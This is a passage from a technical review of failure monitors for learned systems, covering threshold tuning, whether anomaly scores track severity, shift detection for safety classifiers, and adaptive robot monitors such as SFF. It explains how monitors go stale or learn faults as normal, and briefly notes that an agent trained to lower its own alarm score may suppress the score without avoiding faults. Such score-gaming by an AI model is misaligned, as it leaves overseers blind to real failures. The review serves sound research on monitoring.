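### Tuning on known faults

Engineers who have examples of some faults could use them to set the threshold, hoping it will also suit faults they haven't seen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024). They built 24 monitors to reject wrong answers, one for each combination of three image datasets, two network designs and four alarm scores. They exposed each monitor to nine threats, including new categories, blur and adversarial attacks.

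For each threat, they tuned the threshold separately on four sets of images and tested it on new ordinary images and new examples of that threat. One tuning set contained only ordinary images. The others added the threat in question, the other eight threats, or all nine.

Tuning on ordinary images plus the threat itself worked best. Replacing that threat with the other eight worked less well. Adding that threat back alongside the other eight made no significant difference, probably because its examples were too small a share of the total. Dang and colleagues ranked the methods, so their results show which usually did better but not by how much.

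Whether adding the other threats helped depended on which measure the tuning maximised. One measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of errors caught. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising F1 initially set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image, so the researchers rebalanced the data. The other measure was the g-mean, $\sqrt{c\,(1-f)}$, where $c$ is the share of errors caught and $f$ is the false alarm rate. Adding the other threats helped when tuning maximised rebalanced F1 and hurt when it maximised the g-mean. When the researchers used the better measure for each tuning set, ordinary images alone gave a higher g-mean and a similar F1. They therefore recommend tuning on ordinary images alone when the threat is unknown.

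In one example, the mixture of threats contained strange-looking images that the network classified correctly and nearly normal ones that it got wrong. The scores for right and wrong answers both spread out, and the threshold was too low with one measure and too high with the other. Threats closer to those a system is likely to meet might work better, but the study did not test this.

The common rule of accepting 95% of correct answers, which resembles a 5% conformal target, had higher precision than g-mean tuning but scored worse on both F1 and the g-mean. Neither of those two measures accounts for how much harm a mistake does. The g-mean gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting correct answers, whether the error is a mislabelled photo or an undetected runway.

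## Whether a stronger signal means a worse fault

People who see an alarm score, rather than just whether it crossed a threshold, tend to assume that a higher score means a worse fault. A higher score could mean that the monitor has stronger evidence of a fault, that the reading is further from normal, or that the consequences will be more harmful. These often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

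Suppose a camera inspects mugs before a robot arm puts them on a shelf. One mug has a large tea stain and another has a hairline crack. Each image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. The stain changes 2,000 pixels by 0.3, and the crack changes 40 pixels by 0.5.

| | Tea stain | Hairline crack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the mark is real and not camera noise | 99% | 70% |
| Sum of squared pixel differences | 180 | 10 |
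| Largest pixel difference | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harm if the mark is real | none | the mug may break when full of hot coffee |

A monitor that adds up squared differences scores the stain 18 times as high as the crack. Using the largest difference instead would put the crack first, but only because this crack is darker than the stain. A pencil line of the same darkness would score just as high. To rank the mugs by harm, the monitor needs information about which marks weaken a mug, and pictures of intact mugs don't contain it.

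Some published scores mix these meanings. In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026), a language model gives each suspicious stretch of data a confidence value from 0 to 100. The model's instructions define this value as strength of evidence, but they allow a score above 85 for either confirmation from several sources or an extreme deviation. *TORAI* (2026), a method for tracing failures in cloud software, calculates "severity" from each measurement's largest deviation from its normal behaviour. This may help find the faulty service, but a normally very steady measurement can score high after a small, harmless change.

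A score can also stop growing while the deviation keeps growing. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a score calculated from how many of 360 earlier readings were at least as extreme as the new one. If none were, the score takes its maximum value, $\log 721$ or about 6.58, however extreme the new reading is. In one test with a disk fault, four measurements had peak deviations from 10.7 to 133.4, and all four got the same score.

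People's judgements of surprise and severity also differ. For *CAVE* (2025), three annotators rated how surprising and how severe oddities in images were. They tended to rate missing objects and out-of-place objects as the most severe, and found odd text and out-of-place objects the most surprising.

### Images with graded defects

*Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether anomaly scores rise with severity. Its benchmark, MAD-Bench, has six image datasets, each with four to seven severity levels, where level 0 is normal. Two medical datasets already had severity labels. The researchers graded the other four themselves, for example by the economic impact of each type of industrial defect. Ten conventional methods learned only from normal images. Four language models that accept images received three normal examples and then scored each new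 image from 0 to 100.

The main measure is the concordance index, or C-index:

$$C = \frac{\text{pairs in which the more severe image scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of images from different levels}}$$

With only two severity levels, the C-index is the same as the AUROC, apart from the treatment of ties. Suppose an intact mug scores 0.1, a stained one (level 1) 0.8 and a cracked one (level 3) 0.4. The AUROC is 1, because both defective mugs score higher than the intact one. The C-index is 2/3, because the stained mug scores higher than the cracked one, so one of the three pairs is in the wrong order.

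| Dataset | Levels | Best conventional method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog breed against other dogs, cats, birds and flowers | 5 | 80% | 97% |
| Industrial objects and textures (MVTec) | 4 | 81% | 84% |
| Industrial parts (VisA) | 4 | 90% | 78% |
| Skin lesions | 4 | 82% | 86% |
| Retinas damaged by diabetes | 5 | 66% | 69% |
| Chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients | 7 | 67% | 81% |

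The language models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. Their advantage probably comes from general knowledge, such as which skin lesions are cancerous.

The figures above 80% are less impressive than they look. In the dog dataset, a "severe" anomaly is one that is very unlike a dog, so a good result there shows that the score measures unfamiliarity. In the skin dataset, about half of the pairs compare healthy skin with a lesion. A method that detected every lesion but ranked the lesions at random would have a C-index of about 76%. PatchCore, which compares each image with stored normal ones, had an AUROC of 1 on this dataset and a C-index of 77%. Judging from these figures and the number of images at each level, PatchCore ranked the more serious of two lesions higher only about 52% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best conventional method.

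Methods with a higher average AUROC also tended to have a higher average C-index, with a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 would mean both measures put the methods in the same order). But both measures include pairs of normal and abnormal images, so some of this agreement is automatic.

Cao, Trinh and colleagues also regraded the industrial defects by area instead of impact. The C-index of PNI, a conventional method, rose from 79% to 89% on MVTec and from 89% to 93% on VisA, so PNI's scores matched a defect's size more closely than its impact. Every conventional method they retested showed the same pattern. Scoring by size is useful for scratches, where a larger one is usually worse, but the researchers warn that it can underrate a severed electrical wire. The language models' C-index rose by less than one percentage point on VisA but by three to six points on MVTec.

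Users also could not easily set most of the methods to ignore minor defects. When the researchers counted the mildest anomalies as normal, detection usually got worse, because many methods scored mild and serious anomalies about equally high.

Image noise worsened the ranking further. On the skin dataset, it reduced the C-index of the best conventional method from 82% to 48% and that of GPT-4o, the best language model there, from 86% to 55%. Changing the brightness lowered these scores by only two and five points, respectively.

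### Larger faults in machines

A fault in a controlled machine can grow, unlike a defect in a photograph, and its harm depends on what the machine does next. The closest tests on machines vary the size of a fault and measure how well a monitor detects it.

Mittag and colleagues enlarged the movements of the simulated lunar lander by different amounts. As the size of the fault rose from 0.1 to 0.4 and then 0.8, the AUROC of the prediction error rose from 0.608 to 0.826 and then 0.927. At the threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps, 70% of normal steps also raised alarms at the smallest fault size, compared with 17% at the largest. For this fault, a larger disturbance pushes the scores further above normal.

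Detection can also improve suddenly. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) found that accuracy rose sharply once the standard deviation of the sensor noise reached about 0.010, and soon came close to 100%. An alarm from such a monitor means the noise has probably passed that level, but gives little indication of how far.

Larger faults are also easier to identify. In Dahiya and Gupta's diesel-engine tests, small sensor offsets could set off the alarm but lead to the wrong diagnosis, while larger offsets made diagnoses more reliable for all five sensors. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) compared several methods on a simulated robot. Within 0.4 seconds, all of them identified severe faults, which caused large errors in the robot's estimates. Only a method that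 steered the robot to distinguish between possible faults could identify the mild ones.

These results support comparing readings between faults of the same kind, such as two offsets in the same sensor, but not between faults of different kinds. In Danesh and Fern's tests, for instance, the more harmful faults tended to be harder to detect.

The harm a fault causes may not be proportional to its size. The worn gripper from the earlier example holds a light mug but drops a heavy one. An engineer who wants a score to indicate harm therefore has to account for the task as well as the fault.

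### Predicting the size of a model's own errors

For a learned simulator, severity is simply the distance between the predicted state and the true one. The simulator feeds its predictions back in as inputs, so its errors build up over a long prediction, or rollout. Nobody can measure this distance while the simulator is predicting the future in actual use, because the true future state isn't yet known.

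Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, trained a diffusion model to step both forwards and backwards in time. To check a prediction, the model runs $i$ steps forward and then $i$ steps back. An accurate model should return to where it started, so the score measures how far it misses:

$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{MSE}(z_{t-1}, \tilde z_{t-1}) + \mathrm{MSE}(z_t, \tilde z_t)\right]$$

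Here $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ are the two real starting frames in compressed form, $\tilde z_{t-1}$ and $\tilde z_t$ are the frames the model returns to, and MSE is the mean squared error. The model starts from two frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving.

On 50 new simulations of magnetised plasma, the score followed the true error closely. Scheinker used the training simulations to fit a conversion from score to error. For 95% of the new predictions, the converted score was within a factor of 1.29 of the true error. The equivalent factor was 1.92 for a conversion that used only the number of steps, so the score measures more than elapsed time.

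The results varied widely between systems. The table gives the rank correlation between score and error, comparing different rollouts after the same number of steps:

| System | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Magnetised plasma | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Videos of faces | about 0.8 |
| Turbulent fluid | 0.32 to 0.59 |
| Hot and cold gas mixing | 0.11 |

In the mixing gas, the rollouts hardly differ in difficulty, and a single reading is noisy. Scheinker calculates that the correlation between the score and the error there could not exceed about 0.12, even if both reflected the same underlying difficulty. A higher reading is therefore almost useless for telling which of two gas rollouts is worse.

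The score can also saturate. Scheinker tested the plasma model on the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard flow unlike anything in its training data. After 5 and 10 steps, the vortex scored higher than all 50 ordinary simulations. Later it scored higher than only 64% to 88% of them, because the errors in ordinary simulations were approaching the same ceiling. Once a prediction no longer resembles the true state, further mistakes hardly increase the measured error. Converting the score to an error size also became less reliable after 40 steps or more.

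Scheinker compared the round trip with the spread of five sampled predictions, which measures how consistent the model's predictions are. On ordinary plasma simulations, the spread predicted the size of the error slightly better than the round trip did. But after five steps on the vortex, the spread was lower than for any of the 50 ordinary simulations. Ranking by spread would therefore make the least familiar flow look the safest, even though the model's predictions for it were wrong.

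A low round-trip score can also be misleading if the errors cancel. Suppose a ball rolls left, the model predicts that it rolls right, and the backward model returns a ball on either side to the centre. The round trip then ends in the right place despite the wrong prediction. Scheinker's bound rules this out by assuming that each backward step preserves at least a fraction $\mu$ of the difference between two states. If $E_i$ is the true mean squared error after $i$ steps, then

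$$\sqrt{E_i} \le \sqrt{2}\,\mu^{-i}\left(\sqrt{C_i} + \delta_i\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error the backward model makes when it starts from the true final state. With $\mu = 0.9$, $\sqrt{C_i} = 0.02$ and $\delta_i = 0.01$, the true error is at most 0.12 after 10 steps, but the bound is 2.9 after 40. The same low score guarantees far less after a long rollout.

Even a good estimate of prediction error does not measure how much harm the error will cause. A robot's model can add a lot to the mean squared error by getting the whole pattern of a tablecloth wrong, which does no harm, yet add very little by misplacing a mug by a centimetre, which can be enough to make the mug fall off the shelf.

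### Damage signals modelled on pain

Nociception is the detection of stimuli that could damage the body, with or without a feeling of pain. Some engineers give robots a similar signal, which should grow stronger as the risk of damage increases.

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studied such a signal in simulated human workers and machines. The main example is a floor layer whose knees wear out. Before individual differences and noise, the signal from activity $j$ is

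$$s_j = \frac{\ell_j\,S}{\bar\alpha}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the load that the activity puts on the knee, $S$ is a sensitivity that rises with accumulated wear, and $\bar\alpha$ is a constant. The signal therefore rises with load and damage because Maass defined it that way. The simulations test how useful such a signal would be, not whether a real robot's sensors would provide one.

Even this signal can mean different things at the same strength. Kneeling has a load of 90 and laying carpet a load of 75, so kneeling on a fresh knee with $S = 1$ produces the same signal as laying carpet on a worn knee with $S = 1.2$. The signal is also a poor guide to how quickly a particular knee wears out, because everything the worker could observe explained at most 4% of the variation in wear resistance. The worker can use a strong signal to decide when to change activity, but not to estimate how many working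 years are left.

Each year, the simulated worker chooses the mix of eight kinds of work with the highest expected output, subject to a limit on the expected signal. The career ends at 65, or earlier if the worker's knees are too worn for the minimum output. The averages in the table are over 2,000 simulated workers, except those for the trained policies.

| What the worker uses | Career ends at age | Career output |
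|---|---|---|
| No signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Latest signal only | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and memory of earlier signals | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Gentle work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Trained policy, no signal | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained policy, signal and memory | 59.9 | 32.9 |

The signal adds 4.4 years for workers with memory but only about one year for workers without it. Because an activity produces a signal only while the worker is doing it, a worker without memory leaves the painful work, forgets how it felt and goes back to it, on average 6.6 times in a career, whereas a worker with memory never goes back.

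The policies trained by reinforcement learning over many simulated lives already had a good schedule for protecting the knees, so the signal added only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output. Doing gentle work from the first day protected the knees for longer than the signal did, though with less output. Maass doesn't use that as the baseline because a new worker wouldn't know which work is gentlest. But an employer might know, and a rule can replace the signal. When Maass capped kneeling for everyone, the signal and memory shortened careers by an average of one year.

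The benefit varied just as much in simulated machines. A care robot that lifts patients lasted 323 months with the signal and 51 without it. Adding memory cut the 323 months to 289. The robot could already calculate the strain of every activity from its motor signals, so it didn't need memory to find the gentle ones, and memory made it overprotective. For a rover, simple caution added 181 months, and the signal added only 15 more.

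Some artificial nociceptors are designed to give different readings for the same force. *Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that becomes more sensitive in the heat. Its threshold for a dangerous press falls from 0.56 volts at 10 °C to 0.24 volts at 34 °C. It also becomes more sensitive after a very strong press, much as injured skin does. This makes sense if heat or earlier damage makes the next press more dangerous, but it means the output doesn't measure force alone.

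Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, built a graded response into a real robot arm covered with ten pressure pads. The arm converts the rise in pressure into a "pain gain" from 0 to 1:

| Rise in pressure (hectopascals) | Pain gain |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.68 |
| 20 or more | 1 |

The shape of this curve is based on studies of human reflexes, and the pressure limits were chosen by trial on this robot. Above 20 hectopascals, the gain is the same for a firm push and a crushing one. Below that, equally firm touches can produce different gains, because the pressure in a pad also depends on the contact area, the place of contact and the speed of the arm.

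Fifteen people touched the arm and compared three reflexes. One always made the same movement, however hard the person pressed. In the other two, the withdrawal grew with the pain gain; one copied human reflexes, and the other moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. The fixed reflex was voted the safest-feeling by a margin of seven votes, which participants attributed to its predictability. Moving the pad directly away was voted the most appropriate reaction to touch, by a margin of one. The reflex copied from humans sometimes moved part of the arm towards the person. The study measured people's impressions and did not test whether a graded withdrawal prevented more harm than a fixed one.

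## What happens when conditions change after calibration

After calibration, the light changes, the gripper pads wear down, and the company updates the policy. Like the kitchen lamp and the glass mugs in the first section, these changes can shift the scores or disrupt their order, and a new threshold fixes only the first problem.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and each number below is the peak score of one episode:

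| | Successful episodes | Failed episodes | False alarms | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| The scores move | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| The order breaks | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.24, 0.26, 0.45 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes the monitor in the second row. In the third row, a threshold low enough to catch all four failures would also raise an alarm in every successful episode. The problem in the third row is also harder to notice, because false alarms annoy people into looking for the cause, while a monitor that misses every failure raises no alarms to investigate.

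### A threshold that goes out of date

*Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that hangs a load from four motor-driven cables. While the robot held the load still, the researchers blew air at it with a fan and tried to detect the wind from the motors' torque alone. Their score was a Mahalanobis distance from a few seconds of calm data, averaged over one second, and the threshold was the largest distance in those calm data.

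The researchers ran 14 tests, most of them 12 hours long. The torques drifted slowly, which the researchers attributed to outside influences such as temperature. A detector that kept its original model had the alarm on whenever the fan was running, but it was quiet for only 53.8% of the calm time on average, and for only 15.1% of a 12-hour test with no wind. A second version, which refitted its model to recent calm data during the test, also detected all the wind and was quiet for 95.4% of the calm time. The torques therefore still differed between wind and calm, but the old model and threshold were out of date.

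### A probe tested on altered images

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests whether a monitor fitted to one kind of image problem still ranks well under another. The study ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on five long household tasks in the LIBERO simulator and altered only the camera images. The policy completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

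They recorded activations at every step and fitted a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The probe learned to recognise roughly the last 20 steps before a failure in the episodes with the rectangle. In the test, it had to rank the last 15 or so steps before a failure above the other steps of failed episodes:

| Images | AUROC | Average precision |
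|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle, as in fitting | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Camera jitter (the image shifts sideways or up and down) | 0.689 | 0.062 |

A score that measured how much the policy's actions varied when the image changed slightly was at chance (0.496) even with the rectangle.

The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new episodes. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on separate runs, but both used the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed. A test episode could therefore nearly repeat one used for fitting, and the probe could do well by recognising the scene and how far the attempt had got. Elapsed time may also help, as it can in any test that scores single steps. Where the log contained no dropped object, wrong object or stalled progress, Mahato and Ren used the time limit as the moment of failure.

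The jitter test used the same starting positions and seed, although the altered images led the arm to move differently. Part of the fall to 0.689 may therefore come from losing the near-repeats, and only the rest from the new kind of image. Mahato and Ren conclude that the activations separate these steps in hindsight, and that their experiment doesn't test prediction on independent episodes. A third alteration, a change of colours, couldn't test the probe at all because the policy completed all 100 episodes. (This is odd, given that it failed 43 times with normal images.)

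The probe would also have been a poor alarm. When the threshold was set so that 5% of the steps in normal-image runs exceeded it, the probe raised 3.32 separate warnings per episode in those runs. Some of these may have been correct, since the policy often fails on normal images too. But Mahato and Ren counted the warnings in the same runs they had used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more.

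### Detecting that something has changed

Nobody tells a monitor that conditions have changed, so engineers often add a shift detector, which compares recent scores with older ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that flag harmful messages to language models. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

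$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 90% of the old scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, then $D$ is at least 0.3.

Leong ran 800 tests in which the messages changed at a known point. In 86.8% of them, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none in a matching run without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 messages after the change.

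But the messages changed from harmless ones to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that labelled every message correctly would have produced the same jump in its scores. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Accuracy can also fall without a change in the overall set of scores. If the four successful and four failed episodes in the first row of the table above swapped scores, $D$ would be zero because the eight scores would be the same as before, but AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

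A shift detector needs calibration too. When Leong tested the detector on harmless messages from five sources, including code and creative writing, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed messages lowered the rate to 2.6%. This test covered only one of the four classifiers.

Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, about 20% of the messages had to be of the new kind before the detector found the change in 80% of runs. A cumulative-sum test reached the same detection rate with only 4%, though it needed about 930 messages. But its false alarm rate on the mixed harmless messages was close to 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another. Leong didn't resolve the conflict and makes no claim about how well the test works on such messages.

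A shift alarm can be correct without indicating a fault. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), engineers deliberately updated the software behind a parking service, which changed the pattern of processor use. About ten minutes later, all three of the system's shift detectors agreed on an alarm. Such an alarm is a good reason to test the monitor again, but it gives little reason to stop the machine.

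### Preparing for changes in advance

Engineers can also record episodes under some of the likely changes before they calibrate. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) did this for SAFE-type monitors, which predict failure from a VLA's activations. They put extra objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again, and added these episodes to the data used to train the monitor, set its threshold, or both. They tested the monitors under changed conditions. The table gives F1, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

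| Use of the altered episodes | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real arm | π₀-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm in every episode | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Retraining the monitor helped more than resetting its threshold in all four settings. One would expect this if the changes in conditions had disrupted the ranking of the scores as well as shifting their level.

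Despite the gains, an alarm in every episode had a higher F1 than any of the monitors with π₀ on the real arm (last row). If a share $p$ of episodes fails, such an alarm has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. Its F1 of 0.73 means that about 58% of the episodes failed, and constant alarms score well on F1 when failures are that common. The method also requires someone to anticipate the right changes.

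### Learning from every outcome

After each episode of a robot's use, somebody usually finds out whether the task succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues built a monitor, SFF, that learns from these outcomes. They tested it on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four VLAs. For each test, they trained the monitor on ten runs of one task and set its threshold on five more. After further runs of that task, they switched to another task or another version of the policy without giving the monitor any signal of the change.

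A frozen monitor, which never updates, averaged an AUROC of 0.62 before the switch and 0.536 after it. The table shows AUROC after the switch.

| VLA | Runs | Frozen | Retrained from scratch at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π₀.₅ | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π₀ | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

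SFF did better than the frozen monitor for every VLA. It also beat a monitor retrained at exactly the right moment, but by a smaller margin. With π₀, the frozen monitor was just as weak before the switch (0.582), so SFF improved on an already poor monitor rather than recovering lost performance.

SFF keeps most of its network fixed. Each time the policy plans, the fixed part turns the policy's activations into 128 numbers. Adding a constant and the share of the time limit already used gives a list $z$ of 130 numbers. The score is the weighted sum $\theta^\top z$, and only the weights $\theta$ change. After each episode $e$, SFF chooses the weights that minimise

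$$\sum_{k \le e} \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k} \sum_{c \in k} \left(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\right)^2 + a\,\lVert \theta - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

plus a very small penalty on large weights. Here $y_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $n_k$ is the number of times the policy planned in it. Dividing by $n_k$ gives every episode the same total weight, so long failures don't dominate. The factor $\rho = 0.999$ slowly reduces the weight of old episodes. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar\theta$.

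To see how strong this pull is, suppose $z$ were just the constant 1 and ignore the slow forgetting. After $n$ episodes with $F$ failures, the score would be

$$\theta = \frac{F + a\,\bar\theta}{n + a}$$

The real runs used $a = 10$, so the original weight counts as much as ten episodes. If that weight was 0.2 and the next ten episodes all failed, the score would rise to $(10+2)/20 = 0.6$.

SFF needs time to improve after a switch. In the first ten runs, SFF and the frozen monitor both had an AUROC of about 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF had 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. The updates made SFF somewhat worse when conditions had not changed. Before the switch, it averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor.

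Jadhav and colleagues also tested SFF only after the arms had run, by playing the recorded images back through each policy to recover its activations. An operator usually knows when a robot starts a new task, so SFF's advantage over retraining at the switch (0.043) is a fairer measure of its practical value than its advantage over the frozen monitor (0.120).

### A threshold that learns only from successes

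SFF adjusts its threshold $\tau$ separately. An alarm can be false only in a successful episode, so the threshold moves only after successes:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(A - \alpha)$$

$A$ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha = 0.1$ is the target false alarm rate, and $\eta = 0.05$ sets the step size. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance out when one in ten successes causes a false alarm.

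If the threshold were updated using every episode instead of only the successful ones, each correct alarm would raise it and make later failures harder to detect. On one group of simulated tasks, the version that used every episode caught 29.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 0.5% of successful episodes. The success-only version caught 94.1% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.2% of successful episodes.

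The rule guarantees that after $N$ successes the overall false alarm rate is within $21/N$ of the target, which is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes. Unlike an ordinary conformal guarantee, this holds even if conditions change. But it covers only the average over the whole period, and it doesn't cover missed failures. When the light and the objects changed together in simulation, the false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In several test groups, most episodes failed under those conditions, which left few successes to learn from. The real runs provide no evidence on false alarms, because five calibration runs are too few for a 10% target.

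### Where learning from outcomes fell short

Jadhav and colleagues also tested SFF on five groups of simulated tasks, with changes such as dimmer light, a moved camera and worn gripper fingers. SFF raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 in four groups. In the fifth, where the arm ran a version of SmolVLA that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, SFF scored 0.656 and the frozen monitor scored 0.663. That difference could be chance, but SFF showed no benefit. In another group, the distance from the activations of successful episodes scored 0.805 without using any new outcomes, while SFF scored 0.748.

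A version of the monitor that retrained whenever a shift detector raised an alarm ranked failures less well than the frozen monitor in all five groups. Resetting SFF's weights to their original values when conditions changed also lowered its AUROC, even though the researchers supplied the exact time of the change, so outcomes from earlier conditions evidently remained useful.

SFF also needs correct labels. Reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real runs. Leaving out half of the outcomes made little difference in simulation, where there were plenty, but lowered AUROC by 0.060 on the real runs.

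An alarm that stops the arm also removes a label, since nobody learns whether the episode would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping half of the episodes that raised alarms, and AUROC hardly changed. However, their test withheld the missing outcomes only from the weight updates and still used them to adjust the threshold. If every alarm stopped the arm, the monitor would never record a success with an alarm. The threshold would then fall by 0.005 after each success without an alarm and never rise, until almost every episode set off the alarm.

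### How an adaptive monitor can learn a fault

SFF learns from outcomes, but many adaptive monitors treat recent data as normal. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending the alarm after a lasting change in a machine's operation, retraining on the new normal data, and then switching the alarm back on. This prevents persistent false alarms after a harmless change, but if a fault caused the change, the monitor learns to treat the fault as normal.

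Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, simulated this with radio receivers that watch for unauthorised transmitters. Each receiver keeps an estimate $b$ of the normal background power and moves it slightly towards every new measurement $x$:

$$b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(x - b)$$

They used $\eta = 0.015$ and switched on a transmitter for 800 measurements. After about 150, the alarm went quiet, although the transmitter was still on. The formula explains why. Each update removes 1.5% of the remaining difference, so for a receiver working alone, $0.985^{150}$, or about 10%, is left after 150 updates. (In the simulation, receivers also shared their estimates with their neighbours.)

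One remedy is to stop learning while the score is high. In the simulation this kept the alarm on for all 800 measurements, but the true background drifted away from the frozen estimate. After the transmitter switched off, the receiver took about 306 measurements to recover. A version that kept adjusting the estimate along the background's earlier trend while learning was paused took 50.

Neither version detected a transmitter that grew stronger slowly, over 1,200 measurements. When a signal rises by $r$ at each step, the estimate eventually lags it by $r/\eta$. The transmitter's power rose by 1.8 decibels, or 0.0015 per measurement, so the estimate would lag by only $0.0015/0.015 = 0.1$ decibels. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 decibel, so that lag was far too small to set off an alarm.

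An adaptive monitor can miss gripper wear in the same way. Suppose a gripper starts at 10 newtons and loses 0.001 newtons of force per episode. The monitor updates its estimate of normal force once per episode with $\eta = 0.015$, and the alarm triggers when the measured force differs from that estimate by 0.5 newtons. The difference never exceeds 0.07 newtons, so after 2,000 episodes the force has fallen to 8 newtons without triggering the alarm.

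The cable robot's monitor has a related weakness. It refits its model when the score is between 75% and 100% of the threshold, and a slowly growing fault raises the score through this range before it can set off the alarm. Garrido and colleagues switched their fan on abruptly, so their results don't show how the monitor would handle a slow fault.

A monitor that compares new readings with a fixed reference, as the crane monitor AWARE does, will eventually detect a worn gripper, but it will also raise alarms about harmless drift, such as the effect of warm weather on the motors. If wear and warmth change the readings in the same way, the monitor needs other information to tell them apart, such as a thermometer or an occasional inspection.

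Outcome labels help only once a fault causes failures. While the worn gripper still lifts every mug in the house, each success trains SFF to treat the gripper's current behaviour as harmless. This is correct for a failure monitor, but it doesn't help someone who wants to replace the motor before the gripper drops a heavier mug.

### When the policy and the monitor share a weakness

A monitor that uses a policy's activations gets information that the policy has already filtered. If the policy's image encoder produces the same activations for a slipping glass mug as for a steady one, the policy doesn't correct its grip, and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

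A monitor's average miss rate can hide how often it fails on the slips that the policy also fails to correct. Suppose the policy fails to correct 10% of slips, and the monitor misses 20% of all slips. If these failures are independent, 2% of slips get neither a correction nor an alarm. If the monitor misses every slip that the policy fails to correct, the figure is 10%. Testers should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate on the slips that the policy fails to correct.

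A monitor that reads a policy's activations is also tied to one version of that policy. In the real runs that Jadhav and colleagues used, each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so when the task changed, the frozen monitor received activations from a network it had not been fitted to. An engineer who updates a policy therefore needs to test its monitor again, even if the environment has not changed. Training an agent to lower its own alarm score can also stop the alarm from indicating real faults, because the agent may learn to lower the score without avoiding the faults.

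*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only the camera images and the instruction, so engineers can replace the policy without changing the monitor's inputs. But the monitor shares the policy's cameras, so a dirty lens can cause errors in both. Some faults also don't appear in the images. In one of the simulated tests of SFF, Jadhav and colleagues cut the friction of the gripper's fingers to 3% of normal. The failure rate rose from 12% to 38%, but the fingers looked the same. A monitor that works only from images can't detect this fault until an object starts to slip.

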